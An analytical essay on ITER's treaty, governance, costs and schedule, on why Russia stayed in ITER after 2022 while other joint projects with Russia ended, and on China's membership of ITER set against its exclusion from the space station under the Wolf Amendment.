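4. **Delivery.** Ships bring the finished coils to a port near Marseille, and convoys carry them to the site at night, on roads that France modified for the purpose.
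5. **Assembly.** Workers in France join two coils to a thermal shield and one sector of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the plasma. A crane lowers the finished module, which weighs about 1,250 tonnes and forms one-ninth of the ring, into the reactor pit.

A single module can therefore contain cable from six members, coils wound in Japan or Europe, and a vessel sector from Europe or South Korea. The American-made modules in the central solenoid contain Japanese cable.

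Because prices differ so much between countries, the project keeps its accounts in an invented currency, the ITER Unit of Account, worth about €2,132 in 2025. A member earns the agreed number of units when it completes a part, regardless of what it spent. If a Japanese coil costs twice the estimate, Japan pays the difference and gets no extra credit.

### Why several members make the same part

Having one factory make all the coils would have been simpler. The ITER Organization acknowledges that sharing out the most important components "considerably added to the complexity of the project", and that a pure construction project would have been organised differently. The members accepted the added complexity because each wanted its own industry to be ready to build a demonstration power plant afterwards.

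Part of the cost comes from duplicate tooling and testing, and part comes from interfaces, where one member's work has to fit another's. Going from four members to seven raises the number of possible pairs from 6 to 21. This is a crude measure, since not every pair shares an interface, but ITER names the extra interfaces as one cause of its rising costs.

Every member also has to wait for the slowest or least accurate supplier. In 2022 the ITER Organization disclosed that the thermal shield's cooling pipes had cracks and that the edges of some vessel sectors were too uneven to weld together as planned. The repairs helped push back the whole schedule.

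Some members learn more than others. Six know how to make the cable, but only Europe and Japan have wound the toroidal field coils. A member that left would keep its factories and trained workers but would lack practice in assembling the pieces, because that happens in France.

Duplicating production makes more sense in terms of relative gains than in engineering terms. It gives several members their own production lines and makes it less likely that one member will end the project as the only country able to build a vital part.

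### Who decides, and by what majority

The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), or ITER Agreement, took effect in October 2007. It puts a Council in charge, with up to four representatives from each member. Article 6 sets out how the Council makes decisions.

| Decision | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Choosing the Director-General, the total budget, cost shares, new members | Unanimity |
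| The annual budget, senior staff | Consensus if possible, otherwise a vote weighted by contribution |
| Moving a component from one member to another | Council approval and the consent of the members concerned |
| Safety and licensing | The ordinary procedure, plus the agreement of Euratom as host |

The treaty leaves the exact voting weights and majorities to the Council's rules. Europe pays for almost half the construction, but on questions that need unanimity it has no more power than India. Any one member can block a new Director-General or a larger total budget, but a weighted vote can overrule it on each year's spending within the agreed total.

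Article 7 of the ITER Agreement bars the Director-General and staff from taking instructions from any government. The International Space Station has no equivalent rule, since its crews and controllers work for national agencies.

### What the members share, and what they may hold back

Article 10 of the ITER Agreement and its annex cover inventions (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006). If a Japanese company finds a better way to insulate a coil while working on an ITER contract, the company or Japan can own the patent. South Korea gets a free licence to use the method in publicly funded fusion research. If a Korean company wants to use the method in a commercial reactor, Japan must offer a licence on terms at least as good as those it gives others.

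The rules are weaker if the method rests on a trade secret that the company had before ITER. The ITER Organization may use the secret for free to build, run and repair the reactor, but must keep it confidential. For South Korea's own research, Japan only has to make its "best efforts" to sell a licence or the finished part, and a licence doesn't give workers the skill to wind a coil. ITER tells the public that members benefit from all the intellectual property the project generates. This is true for research, but it leaves out the commercial terms and the trade secrets that predate the project.

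Article 20 requires members to use whatever they receive or produce under the treaty solely for peaceful purposes. It doesn't restrict technology they develop independently. It also doesn't require any member to transfer material, equipment or technology in breach of its export control laws. The space station treaty makes the same exception.

### Leaving, staying and running out of time

Any member except the host has been able to give notice of withdrawal since October 2017, ten years after the treaty took effect. Under Article 26, withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the member gives notice, so notice given in 2027 would end membership at the end of the 2028 financial year. The member still owes its full contribution to construction, and if it leaves once the reactor is running, it must also pay its share of the dismantling cost. All licences the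 member received or granted remain in force.

A government that left during construction would save only its share of the running costs, but would lose its vote and its place in the experiments. On paper, this is a much stronger deterrent to leaving than the year's notice required by the station treaty. But the ITER treaty sets no penalty for paying late, and the United States kept its seat when Congress cut most of the American contribution for 2008.

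The treaty also has no clause for expelling a member. General treaty law lets the other parties act together against one that commits a serious breach, but a member that delivers its parts on time while fighting a war elsewhere has not obviously breached this treaty. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported that Russia was still a member in September 2026.

Each member may soon have more leverage, because the treaty is due to expire before the reactor finishes its main work. The treaty lasts 35 years, until October 2042, and reserves up to the last five for shutting the reactor down. Under the current schedule, operation with deuterium and tritium starts in 2039. The Council can extend the treaty by at most ten years, and must decide unanimously by October 2036. Even the full extension would end in 2052, before the planned 15 years of deuterium–tritium operation were complete.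 The members would have to shorten the programme, agree on a treaty amendment that all of them must ratify, or sign a new treaty. Any member could refuse, or demand concessions in return for agreeing.

### Costs and schedule in 2026

Europe pays about 45.5 per cent of construction costs, and the other six members pay about 9.1 per cent each. For operation, Europe's share falls to 34 per cent. Japan and the United States pay 13 per cent each, and China, India, South Korea and Russia pay 10 per cent each. The project puts running costs at 188,000 units of account a year, or about €400 million at the 2025 rate.

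Nobody can give a reliable total for construction, since each member pays its own factories in its own currency and does not have to publish the costs. The first estimate, from 2001, was €5 billion, which excluded some labour costs and any allowance for inflation or unexpected costs. A later estimate, based on European prices, was about €13 billion, and the 2016 schedule added €4 billion. *Nuclear fusion*, a 2026 European Parliament briefing by Evroux, gives €18 billion to €22 billion.

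That range is hard to reconcile with a newer figure. Feore (2026) reports in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* that the EU's auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion in October 2025, up by €4.2 billion. The two numbers can't measure the same thing, and the auditors' figure probably includes more than construction. If it covered only construction, and everyone's costs were in line with Europe's, the total would be about €57 billion. Paul Dabbar, an American energy official, gave a Senate subcommittee an estimate of $65 billion in 2018, according to a post republished by the Lifeboat Foundation. The true cost is very likely well above €22 billion, but nobody has published the accounts that would show by how much.

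In 2016 the members planned a first plasma in 2025 and deuterium–tritium operation in 2035. The plan they approved in 2024, after the pandemic and the repairs, calls for the magnets to reach full energy in 2036 and deuterium–tritium operation to start in 2039. ITER (2025) reported that work was slightly ahead of this plan and costing less than expected.

Workers installed the sixth of the nine modules almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Europe finished its last vessel sector in October. On 25 and 26 November, a crane lowered the seventh module between two others with less than five centimetres to spare on each side, and the last two should follow by mid-2027 (Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026)). Being ahead of schedule is modest evidence of recovery, because the schedule is only two years old and had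 already delayed the main experiments by four years.

### How far a joint body runs ITER

ITER meets the definition of shared control better than Apollo–Soyuz or the space station. No member can direct the reactor alone, the staff answer to the Council, and the ITER Organization itself holds the French nuclear licence.

France has more power over the project than its place inside Euratom's delegation suggests. Under Article 14, the organisation must follow French safety law. The French regulator must authorise key steps in assembly and operation, so it can stop the machine, though it cannot tell the staff which experiments to run. In April 2026 the regulator agreed to exempt the vacuum vessel from rules for pressure equipment, which the Council welcomed because it would save time and money (ITER (2026)). France could also seize the site, and the other members' best protection is that France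 would have little use for an experimental reactor without their parts and people.

The joint body has authority only over the ITER project, and each of the seven members keeps control of its own fusion technology. National agencies choose and pay the contractors. The members also run fusion programmes outside the Council's authority, so a member that lost every Council vote could still pursue fusion at home. By Evroux's figures, the United States spent €681 million on its fusion energy science programme in 2025, of which only 21 per cent went to ITER. China aims to generate electricity from fusion by around 2030, and South Korea wants a demonstration reactor by 2035.

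### Is fusion power decisive or merely valuable?

Governments increasingly talk about fusion as a race. In its December 2026 strategy, the European Commission aims to have the rules and financing for commercial plants in place by 2034. American companies account for 53 per cent of global private investment in fusion, Chinese companies for 34 per cent and EU companies for 5 per cent, according to the European agency for ITER.

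Evroux cites modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which fusion supplies 38 to 50 per cent of the world's electricity by 2100 in the most optimistic scenarios. These scenarios assume that a plant costs between $2,800 and $5,600 per kilowatt of capacity in 2050, while the study's base case assumes about $8,000. If fusion stays that expensive, the first country to master it will have an impressive product to export but little economic advantage.

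Even cheap fusion would change the balance of power between states slowly, unlike a weapon that could disarm an opponent before it could respond. A state with fusion would need decades to replace its existing power stations, and rivals without it could still use gas, uranium, wind and sunlight. Those rivals would see the fusion plants being built and have time to copy or buy them.

Fusion's military uses are small but real. Tritium increases the power of nuclear warheads, and neutrons from a fusion reactor could turn uranium placed around the chamber into plutonium, so ITER goes too far when it states that fusion presents no risk of nuclear proliferation. But existing nuclear powers have other sources of both materials, and a state seeking its first bomb would find enriching uranium far easier than building a tokamak. Fusion power is valuable but not decisive by the definition used here,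 at least on any timescale that governments plan for.

Laser fusion, another branch of fusion research, has closer links to weapons. It crushes a small fuel pellet with intense light, and governments developed it mainly to simulate nuclear explosions. In 2022 an experiment at an American laser facility produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, becoming the first of any kind to pass a Q of 1. The United States spent €589 million on this work in 2025, about four times its contribution to ITER, and the Council controls none of it. Military secrecy would have made a joint laser project much harder to agree on, but it need not have decided the matter, because ITER's designers had a sound technical reason to choose the tokamak, which was further advanced as a source of power.

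## Which joint projects with Russia survived the 2022 invasion

When Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, it was a partner in ITER, the International Space Station, a European mission to Mars, a launch site in South America and experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The war strained all of these projects at once, so comparing what happened to them gives some idea of what holds a joint project together.

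At a meeting in Paris on 16 and 17 March 2022, the council of the European Space Agency (ESA) suspended its Mars mission with Russia but kept the agency in the International Space Station, according to *The decision was reached by ESA during the Council meeting* (2022), a summary from the Italian space agency (ASI).

### The Mars rover and the Soyuz launches

ExoMars was a joint search by ESA and Roscosmos for traces of past life on Mars. Its first mission, in 2016, put an orbiter around the planet, but its lander crashed. The second was to launch in September 2022 with a European rover, a Russian rocket and a Russian platform to land the rover. After the council's vote, ESA's head, Josef Aschbacher, called the launch "practically impossible but also politically impossible", DW's *ESA won't go to Mars this year* (2022) reported. In July the council told him to end the cooperation with Roscosmos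 on the rover and landing platform, according to ESA's *Cancelled* (2022).

Europe had spent more than €1 billion on ExoMars by then and was left with a finished rover but no way to launch or land it. In November 2022 ESA's member states agreed to pay for a European lander to replace Russia's, with American help, and moved the launch to 2028.

Soyuz rockets had carried European satellites from French Guiana since 2011. Two days after the invasion began, Roscosmos responded to European sanctions by halting these launches and recalling its staff. ESA put its Soyuz missions on hold only after that, according to an ESA release republished by SciTechDaily. Europe was short of rockets at the time, because Ariane 5 was close to retirement and Ariane 6 did not fly until July 2024. ESA had to buy launches from SpaceX for its Euclid space telescope and some of Europe's navigation satellites. Roscosmos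 lost a reliable customer and its only launch site near the equator.

### CERN and the Dubna institute

Russia was an observer at CERN and had a cooperation agreement with it, but was never a member state. CERN suspended the observer status in March 2022. Science|Business' *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia* (2022) reported that CERN announced in June that it would exclude Russia when the agreement expired in 2024. The agreement ended on 30 November 2024, and several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their place in CERN's experiments. Russians who worked for institutes elsewhere could stay. The experiments had more than two years to reassign the Russians' work, which made the break much less disruptive than the one at ESA.

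CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, north of Moscow. The institute is legally an international organisation with several member states, although Russia pays most of its budget. CERN's members could have ended this agreement too, and Ukraine wanted them to. In practice, the institute does not seem very separate from the Russian state. Its director was part of the delegation that Russia's science minister led to ITER in July 2026.

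Other European bodies cut their Russian ties within weeks or months. EUROfusion (2022), the consortium of European fusion laboratories, suspended all engagement with Russian public bodies and state companies and closed its computers to scientists in Russia. The European Commission ended 117 Russian participations in Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme, under EU sanctions against bodies that the Russian state mostly owns or controls, according to *Informal COMPET Prague Lunch Debate*, an EU discussion paper. EUROfusion does the same science as ITER and gets much of its money from the same source, so governments cannot have kept ITER going only because they thought fusion harmless.

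### A magnet without a ship

In March 2022 Jan Panek, the European Commission official responsible for ITER, told a committee of the European Parliament that the ITER Agreement had no provision for excluding a signatory. He thought some form of sanction was technically possible but would require a "very sensitive discussion" among members including China and India, which had not condemned the invasion. Science|Business' *Russian participation in ITER nuclear fusion project 'not an easy subject'* (2022) also reports that Ukraine's Council of Young Scientists had called for a ban.

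Russia was making parts for 25 of the ITER reactor's systems. They included superconducting material for the magnets and eight gyrotrons, a third of the planned total, which heat the plasma with microwaves. The largest part was poloidal field coil 1, a ring-shaped magnet that sits at the top of the reactor. It is nine metres wide, weighs 200 tonnes and took more than eight years to make.

The coil was due to leave St Petersburg in May 2022. The EU had exempted ITER from its sanctions but had closed its ports to Russian ships, and the project struggled to find another vessel. That July, Leonardo Biagioni of Fusion for Energy, the agency that manages Europe's contribution to ITER, said that some Russian shipments had stopped and that this would probably delay the project. An ITER spokesman replied that there had been "remarkably little effect".

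Russia shipped its magnet coil for ITER on 1 November, six months late. "Without (the Russian coil), the tokamak will not work," Leonid Khimchenko, an ITER scientist, said in Euronews' *Despite tensions, Russia is shipping a giant magnet to France*. The delay did not slow the project because workers were not going to install the coil for several years. Russian electrical equipment had kept arriving overland, a few weeks late. The EU's auditors still warned that month that Russia's involvement risked further delays and higher costs, Science|Business reported.

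On this evidence, the spokesman was closer to the truth than Biagioni. The cracked pipes and uneven vessel sectors that ITER disclosed in 2022 delayed the project far more than the war did. In October 2024, ITER's Director-General, Pietro Barabaschi, told reporters in Russia that difficulties with shipping and administration had not affected how the team carried out the project, according to AFP's *Fusion project with Russia faces 'rough sea': chief* (2024).

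### The Commission's answer and the new ties of 2026

In May 2025 three centre-right members of the European Parliament asked what the Commission intended to do about Russia's place in ITER. They pointed out that the Commission's plan for ending the EU's dependence on Russian nuclear energy did not mention fusion. In *Russia's involvement in ITER*, Teodorescu Måwe (2025) called Russia's full membership "deeply problematic" but conceded that excluding one party was impossible in practice without endangering the whole project.

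Dan Jørgensen, the EU's energy commissioner, confirmed in July that the EU could not exclude Russia from ITER, according to Leave Russia (2025), a database of organisations' ties with the country. He said only Moscow could decide to leave, but its influence was "minimised", according to a Euractiv summary in Ground News' *EU says it can't kick Russia out of flagship nuclear fusion project*.

Later events are hard to reconcile with "minimised". On 4 June 2026 Barabaschi signed an agreement in St Petersburg with the Kurchatov Institute, the state nuclear research centre where Soviet scientists built the first tokamak. It covers exchange of scientific information, joint research, training for young scientists and engineers, and joint supervision of doctoral students. ITER (2026) also reports that the institute made Barabaschi an honorary doctor.

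In July a team from the institute came to France to discuss possible joint work, including on disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly collapses, and on runaway electrons, which can damage the reactor's walls. They also discussed training tokamak operators. The science minister, Valery Falkov, arrived the next day with a delegation of 20 and called ITER "a unique space of trust", according to ITER (2026).

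Russia's seat at ITER, its payments and the parts it supplies all follow from the 2006 treaty, but ITER could have declined to sign the Kurchatov agreement without breaking any obligation to Russia. Jørgensen's legal answer therefore does not explain why ITER signed it.

At a congress of young scientists in St Petersburg in December 2026, Mikhail Kovalchuk, the president of the Kurchatov Institute, said "we have agreed" that Russians will take up several posts in ITER's management. *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位* (2026) is the source for this statement, a report from the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik. Kovalchuk did not name the posts, and ITER is not known to have confirmed them. If the appointments happen, they will give Russia more information and standing but not control, because ITER's staff answer to the Council rather than to their governments.

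Asked whether ITER could go on without Russia, Alain Bécoulet, its deputy director-general for science, said it was out of the question. He said that if the Russian deliveries he was expecting did not come, "we will get stuck, we will stop". The state agency TASS carried his remarks, and Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026) relayed them.

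### How hard would Russia be to replace?

Bécoulet said that nobody else supplies what Russia supplies. That is true under the contracts, which assign each member its own share of the work. But other members have some of the same skills. Europe supplied the other five ring magnets, Japan also makes gyrotrons for ITER, and several members made superconducting cable. Bécoulet was also speaking to a Russian news agency at an event that the Russian government helped to organise, where an ITER official would be unlikely to play down Russia's importance.

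He is probably right that work would stop for a while. Another member would have to take on the contract, set up tooling and prove that its parts met the specification, and the reactor cannot run with a third of one heating system missing. But the problem shrinks with each delivery. Some of Russia's large components have arrived, while others are on the way or still to come. The big coil has left Russia, and the first of four Russian stands for testing the reactor's diagnostic plugs reached France in November 2025, according to Atom Media's *Russia Delivers Key Equipment for the ITER International Fusion Reactor*, a press release from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. The parts that Bécoulet listed as Russian work also include pieces of the inner wall and of the divertor, which takes the most intense heat from the plasma.

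There is no public estimate of what it would cost to replace the parts Russia has not yet delivered to ITER. Russia's whole share is about 9.1 per cent of construction, or €1.6 billion to €2 billion if construction costs €18 billion to €22 billion. The true construction cost is probably higher, and a European or Japanese factory might charge more than a Russian one for the same part, but Russia has already delivered much of its share. A plausible guess is that replacing the remaining parts would cost hundreds of millions of euros, plus the cost of delaying a half-built reactor.

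### The argument over keeping Russia in

Critics object first to Rosatom, whose ITER Project Centre is responsible for the Russian deliveries. Rosatom also builds Russia's nuclear warheads, and since the invasion it has become a large supplier of conventional arms. *Rosatom is a Military Supplier*, a 2026 commentary by Danylyuk and Dolzikova for the London defence institute RUSI, cites the head of one Rosatom weapons laboratory, who said in April that year that it makes more than 100,000 drone warheads a year. Rosatom also runs the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, which Russian troops seized from Ukraine.

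Rosatom works for both ITER and the war in the same city, Glazov. It set up a plant there to make superconductors for the reactor, with a capacity of 30 tonnes a year, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*. Rosatom's Chepetsk Mechanical Plant is also in Glazov, and Danylyuk and Dolzikova report, citing Ukrainian intelligence, that it makes armour-piercing ammunition. This does not mean that superconducting wire ends up in shells.

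*The unpeaceful atom* (Lapenko, 2026) makes the fullest case against Russia's membership of ITER. Lapenko, who works for the Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group, argues that ITER gives Russia access to dual-use knowledge of superconductors, magnets, extreme cold and the control of complex processes. Lapenko adds that the legal immunities of an international organisation make sanctions harder to enforce, and that the institutes doing the work also serve Russia's defence sector. Lapenko accepts that CERN is not legally comparable to ITER, but takes it as proof that governments can end scientific cooperation when they want to.

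Membership also gives Russia a say in other countries' ties to ITER. Britain left ITER when it left the EU's nuclear programme, and in 2023 it considered a looser association. Any new formal tie would need the consent of ITER's members, including Russia, according to Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (2023).

Defenders reply that the treaty binds Europe as well as Russia, and that a host that forced out one member would make the others, particularly China and India, worry about the billions they have committed. They also point to the parts Russia supplies. A scientist who worked on the coil said in 2022 that "everyone would lose" if the cooperation stopped. Anatoly Krasilnikov, the head of Rosatom's ITER centre, told TASS in *Nobody can expel Russia from ITER, expert clarifies* that it would be "silly" for a member to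 leave, given what it would still owe under the treaty. That rule also gives Europe a reason not to force Russia out, because Russia could argue that a member owes these debts only if it leaves by choice.

The dual-use objection would have been stronger twenty years ago. Sputnik's report describes a domestic superconductor industry as the greatest benefit Russia has had from ITER, and Russia would keep that industry even if it lost its seat. It could still gain experience of assembling and running the reactor, which is valuable for building power stations but has little obvious use in the war in Ukraine.

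ITER is also not a large source of foreign money for Rosatom, since Russia pays its own factories for the parts. By contrast, Danylyuk and Dolzikova report that EU countries imported €465 million of nuclear fuel assemblies and related parts from Russia in 2025, and more than €312 million of enriched uranium. The two want the EU to sanction all of Rosatom, including its international projects, and to allow exceptions only under narrow licences. They do not discuss ITER, but it produces no electricity and so would have trouble qualifying for a licence meant mainly for nuclear safety and energy security.

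Neither side has a complete answer. The treaty is a good reason to leave Russia's seat alone, and the missing parts are a good reason to let its shipments through, but neither is a reason to start new joint research with the Kurchatov Institute. A middle course between expelling Russia and continuing as before would be to hold it to its existing obligations and start nothing new. Panek suggested something similar in 2022, saying that Europe could reconsider whether to let Russian companies work on Europe's share of the project. In September 2026, *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare* (Andersen, 2026) described a continuing EU debate about reducing Russia's role, driven by worry about strategic dependence rather than a wish to shut out Russian scientists.

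### What separated the survivors from the rest

| Project | Legal power to expel Russia or end its part | Irreplaceable parts | Money already spent | Danger of abrupt exit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | None | Replaceable only after long delay | Well over €10 billion | Stalled construction | Continued |
| Space station | None | Yes, the thrusters | Tens of billions of dollars | Uncontrolled fall from orbit | Continued |
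| ExoMars rover | Yes | Rocket and lander, six years to replace | Over €1 billion | None to life | ESA ended it in 2022 |
| Soyuz in French Guiana | Yes | No, but other rockets were scarce | Hundreds of millions of euros | Stranded satellites | Russia ended it in 2022 |
| CERN and Russia | Yes, at expiry | No | Small share of CERN's costs | Slight | CERN ended it in 2024 |
| CERN and Dubna | Yes, at expiry | No | Small share of CERN's costs | Slight | Continued |
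| EUROfusion and Russia | Yes | No | Little | None | EUROfusion suspended it in 2022 |

The pattern of which projects survived best matches whether Russia's partners had the legal power to end its participation. They could not legally expel Russia from ITER or the space station, and both projects continued. Of the five arrangements that the partners were free to end, only CERN's agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna is still running.

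The other explanations do not fit ExoMars well. ESA's council gave up the mission even though the agency had spent heavily, the rover was ready, launch was six months away and only Russia had a lander. Danger to life explains well why cooperation on the space station survived, but it does not explain ITER, where nobody would have died if Russia had left.

The law cannot be the whole explanation, though. The EU had no power to take away Russia's seat at ITER, but it could have made the seat nearly worthless by ending the project's exemption from sanctions and blocking Russian parts at the border. It most likely chose not to because it wanted the parts. A rule against expulsion also cannot stop a partner from leaving. ITER and the space station therefore needed Russia to stay, whereas it pulled out of French Guiana.

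Seven cases prove very little. If a feature unrelated to survival applied to two of the seven projects at random, both would be among the three survivors one time in seven. With four such features, the chance that at least one would fit this well is about 46 per cent. The count also depends on how one divides the cases. If Dubna counts as part of CERN, the legal explanation has no clear exception.

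The features also tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Governments tend to write the most binding treaties for the most expensive and longest projects, so ITER and the station score high in several columns. ITER may eventually help to separate the effects. Once Russia has delivered its last major part, the treaty will still protect its seat, but Europe will have much less to lose from a quarrel. If European governments then start looking for ways to remove Russia, that would suggest that their need for Russian parts did more to keep it in the project than the Commission's legal answer implied.

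## China inside ITER and outside the space station

China has been a member of ITER since the treaty took effect but has never been a partner in the International Space Station. According to Miller's table, China and the United States have been rivals since 1996, so the United States accepted a rival into one project while keeping it out of the other. China has since become a leader in both fusion and spaceflight, which makes it hard to tell what difference either decision made.

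### The security fears of the late 1990s

In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket carrying an American-built communications satellite crashed near its launch site and killed people in a village. Insurers wanted an outside review, which included engineers from the satellite's maker, Loral, and another American company, Hughes. Their findings reached China without the export licence that American law required. The fault was in the rocket's guidance system, and the skills needed to fix such a fault also help make missiles more accurate.

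A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that American companies had helped make Chinese rockets more reliable, and that China had stolen design information on American nuclear warheads. Scholars at Stanford challenged much of the committee's evidence that December, but Congress had already required the government to license communications satellites as munitions from March 1999. This in effect ended launches of American satellites on Chinese rockets.

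In 2007 Li Xueyong, a Chinese vice-minister of science, said China hoped to take part in the space station, but the partners never invited it.

### What the Wolf Amendment forbids

In April 2011 Frank Wolf, the Virginia congressman who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, had a ban on cooperation with China written into a spending law. Congress has renewed it every year since. *Public Law 119–74* (2026) bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money to plan or carry out any bilateral programme or contract with China or a Chinese-owned company, or to host official Chinese visitors at NASA sites.

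Congress can authorise an exception by law. NASA can also make one if, after consulting the FBI, it certifies that the activity poses no risk of passing on technology or data that matter to national or economic security. It must also certify that the activity will not involve knowing contact with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. NASA must send the certification to Congress and the FBI at least 30 days before the activity, with the agenda and a list of the main participants. The no-risk standard is very hard to meet, since almost any conversation between engineers carries some risk.

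Wolf describes the rule as stricter than it is. In his foreword to *Research Security for America's Future in Space*, a May 2026 report by the House Select Committee on China, he writes that an activity needs both authorisation from Congress and certification by the FBI. The law requires only one of these, and the certification comes from NASA.

The committee counts fewer than 50 certifications, or about three a year. NASA used the exception in 2023 to let scientists with NASA funding apply to study Moon rock that a Chinese probe had brought back. In 2013 NASA applied the law too broadly when one of its centres turned Chinese astronomers away from a conference on distant planets. The centre reversed the decision after American scientists threatened a boycott and Wolf himself objected that the law did not cover such meetings.

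Multilateral work is still legal, and the amendment doesn't mention the space station. But each partner agency has its own memorandum with NASA, so China could hardly have joined without the kind of bilateral agreement that the law forbids. China had already been outside the station for more than a decade before 2011, so the amendment made an existing policy much harder to change.

### Proposals to widen the ban in 2026

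The 2026 act covers spending up to 30 September, after which the ban depends on the next spending law. Stopgap laws normally carry such conditions forward. The U.S. Congress' *HR 7273* (2026), a NASA bill introduced early that year, would extend the ban to the National Space Council, which advises the president. It would also cover any company incorporated under Chinese law, including the Chinese subsidiaries of American and European firms.

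The White House budget office has proposed a rule that would in effect extend the amendment to every federal agency and every scientist with federal funding, according to *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' account of reporting by The Washington Post. Nearly half a million people and organisations sent in comments, and about 88 per cent of the 50,000 that the Post analysed were negative. The rule was due to take effect in December, but McLean (2026), in *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say*, still described it as a proposal on 7 December.

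ITER is multilateral, so a rule modelled on the amendment would probably not affect the American contribution to the reactor. But it could stop the experiments that American fusion laboratories have for years run directly with Chinese ones.

### Tiangong and the lunar base

China launched the core of its Tiangong station in April 2021 and added two laboratory modules in 2022. Together the three modules weigh about 70 tonnes, a sixth as much as the International Space Station. Crews of three normally stay six months, and the station has been occupied continuously since June 2022. China alone owns and commands it. Its docking gear closely resembles the Russian androgynous system that descended from Apollo–Soyuz.

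An accident in November 2025 showed how well China can manage alone. Debris damaged a window of a docked Shenzhou ship, so its crew went home in the newer Shenzhou that had brought their replacements, leaving the replacements without a safe way back. China launched an uncrewed ship for them 11 days later. Russia had needed about ten weeks to replace the leaking Soyuz that stranded Frank Rubio.

China is also planning a base on the Moon with Russia. The two countries' space agencies signed a memorandum on the International Lunar Research Station in March 2021, and they aim to have a basic version near the south pole by about 2035. In 2025 they agreed to work on a nuclear power plant for the station. According to CNN's *This year could mark a space-race tipping point* (2026), China intends to have a permanent settlement on the Moon by 2040. Both China and the United States are interested in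 the south pole because scientists think it has ice, which could supply water, air and rocket fuel.

Russia joined the space station with more experience of living in orbit than any other partner, but it is the weaker partner in its lunar project with China. Russia's only recent Moon lander crashed in August 2023, while China has brought back the first samples from the far side. No published terms specify who will command the base. If each country runs what it builds, as on the space station, China will control most of it.

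### Did exclusion protect American technology?

In Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*, Dean Cheng of the Potomac Institute defends the ban by arguing that the Chinese military is involved even in civil and scientific space work, including at leading universities. He also considers comparisons with Apollo–Soyuz irrelevant because, he says, China does not value transparency as the Soviets did. Bushuyev's long delays over the Soyuz 11 accident suggest that Cheng overstates Soviet transparency, though the Soviets did eventually explain their failures.

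It is hard to show that a ban has worked because nobody can count the leaks it prevented, and much of the available evidence concerns breaches. *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (2026), a report by the Select Committee on China, identifies hundreds of NASA-supported papers that may have violated the amendment because Americans wrote them with Chinese colleagues. Some of those colleagues worked at institutions linked to China's defence industry. The committee started from more than 2,000 papers published over ten years, but some of these had no direct NASA funding and only used NASA's public data.

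In December 2024 the University of Delaware settled a claim that it had failed to disclose a professor's ties to the Chinese government when it took a NASA grant in 2020. *Research Security for America's Future in Space* adds that the professor was scientific lead on a Chinese radar satellite, and that the two jobs seem to have overlapped. The committee asks whether American-funded work helped the satellite but does not show that it did.

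If the committee is right about the scale of the breaches, China's progress since 2011 is a poor test of what strict exclusion would do. The ban also protected less than its supporters believe if most of the papers were harmless. Dan Hart of the Atlantic Council, who argued against Cheng, called the amendment redundant because export controls already cover sensitive technology.

In the 1990s Russia sold China Soyuz equipment and trained two Chinese astronauts near Moscow, while it was also joining the space station as a new partner of the United States. The United States could withhold only its own technology, so China could still buy much of what a country needs to put people in orbit.

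### Did exclusion cause China to build Tiangong?

China planned its own space station before the 2011 Wolf Amendment. Its leadership approved a crewed space programme in September 1992, with a permanent station as the last stage, and approved the station itself in 2010. A small test laboratory, Tiangong-1, reached orbit in September 2011, five months after the amendment, so China must have started building it well before the ban. These dates do not support the headline claim of Space Daily's *China was effectively shut out of the International Space Station* (2026) that the amendment shut China out, "so it built its own".

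It is more plausible that American suspicion in the 1990s merely strengthened the case in Beijing for doing everything at home, and that exclusion removed a cheaper option that some officials might have preferred. Russia's decision in 1993 to fold its planned Mir-2 into the joint station gives this idea some support, but Russia was nearly broke then, unlike China in the 2000s. The United States has welcomed India as a partner, and an Indian astronaut visited the International Space Station in 2025, yet India still plans its own station by 2035. This suggests that a rising power may want its own station even when it is not excluded.

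The United States has lost some influence by excluding China, whatever the effect on Chinese engineering. It supplies no part of Tiangong that it could withhold, and few Americans have seen how the Chinese work. Space Daily points out that if the International Space Station retires around 2030 with no commercial successor ready, Tiangong could be the only permanently crewed station in orbit. China has begun to offer places on Tiangong to other countries, and in 2025 it agreed to train Pakistani astronauts.

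### What China builds for ITER

China mainly supplies ITER with magnets and related equipment. It makes about two-thirds of the superconducting cable for the ring magnets, all 18 of the smaller coils that correct errors in the magnetic field, and the lines that bring current and liquid helium to the magnets. It also supplies magnet supports, power converters and part of the reactor's inner wall.

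Chinese institutes and companies have also won work beyond China's national share. Europe was responsible for five of the six ring magnets but hired the Institute of Plasma Physics in Hefei to make one of them, a coil ten metres across that reached France in 2020. A consortium of Chinese and French companies, led by China Nuclear Power Engineering, has been assembling the core of the reactor since 2019. The assembly work gives Chinese engineers practice at building a large tokamak, which no member can get by making parts at home.

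China has the same rights as the other members to inventions made for ITER, but those rights do not cover everything its engineers learn in France.

In July 2026, ITER's deputy head, Alain Bécoulet, praised China in Xinhua's *La Chine s'impose comme l'un des leaders mondiaux de la fusion* (2026). He said it had started with extremely small laboratories and very little technology or know-how, and was now one of the world's leaders in fusion. He credited the Chinese side of the assembly consortium with beating ITER's expectations on time and cost. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation also help to plan and simulate the reactor's future experiments.

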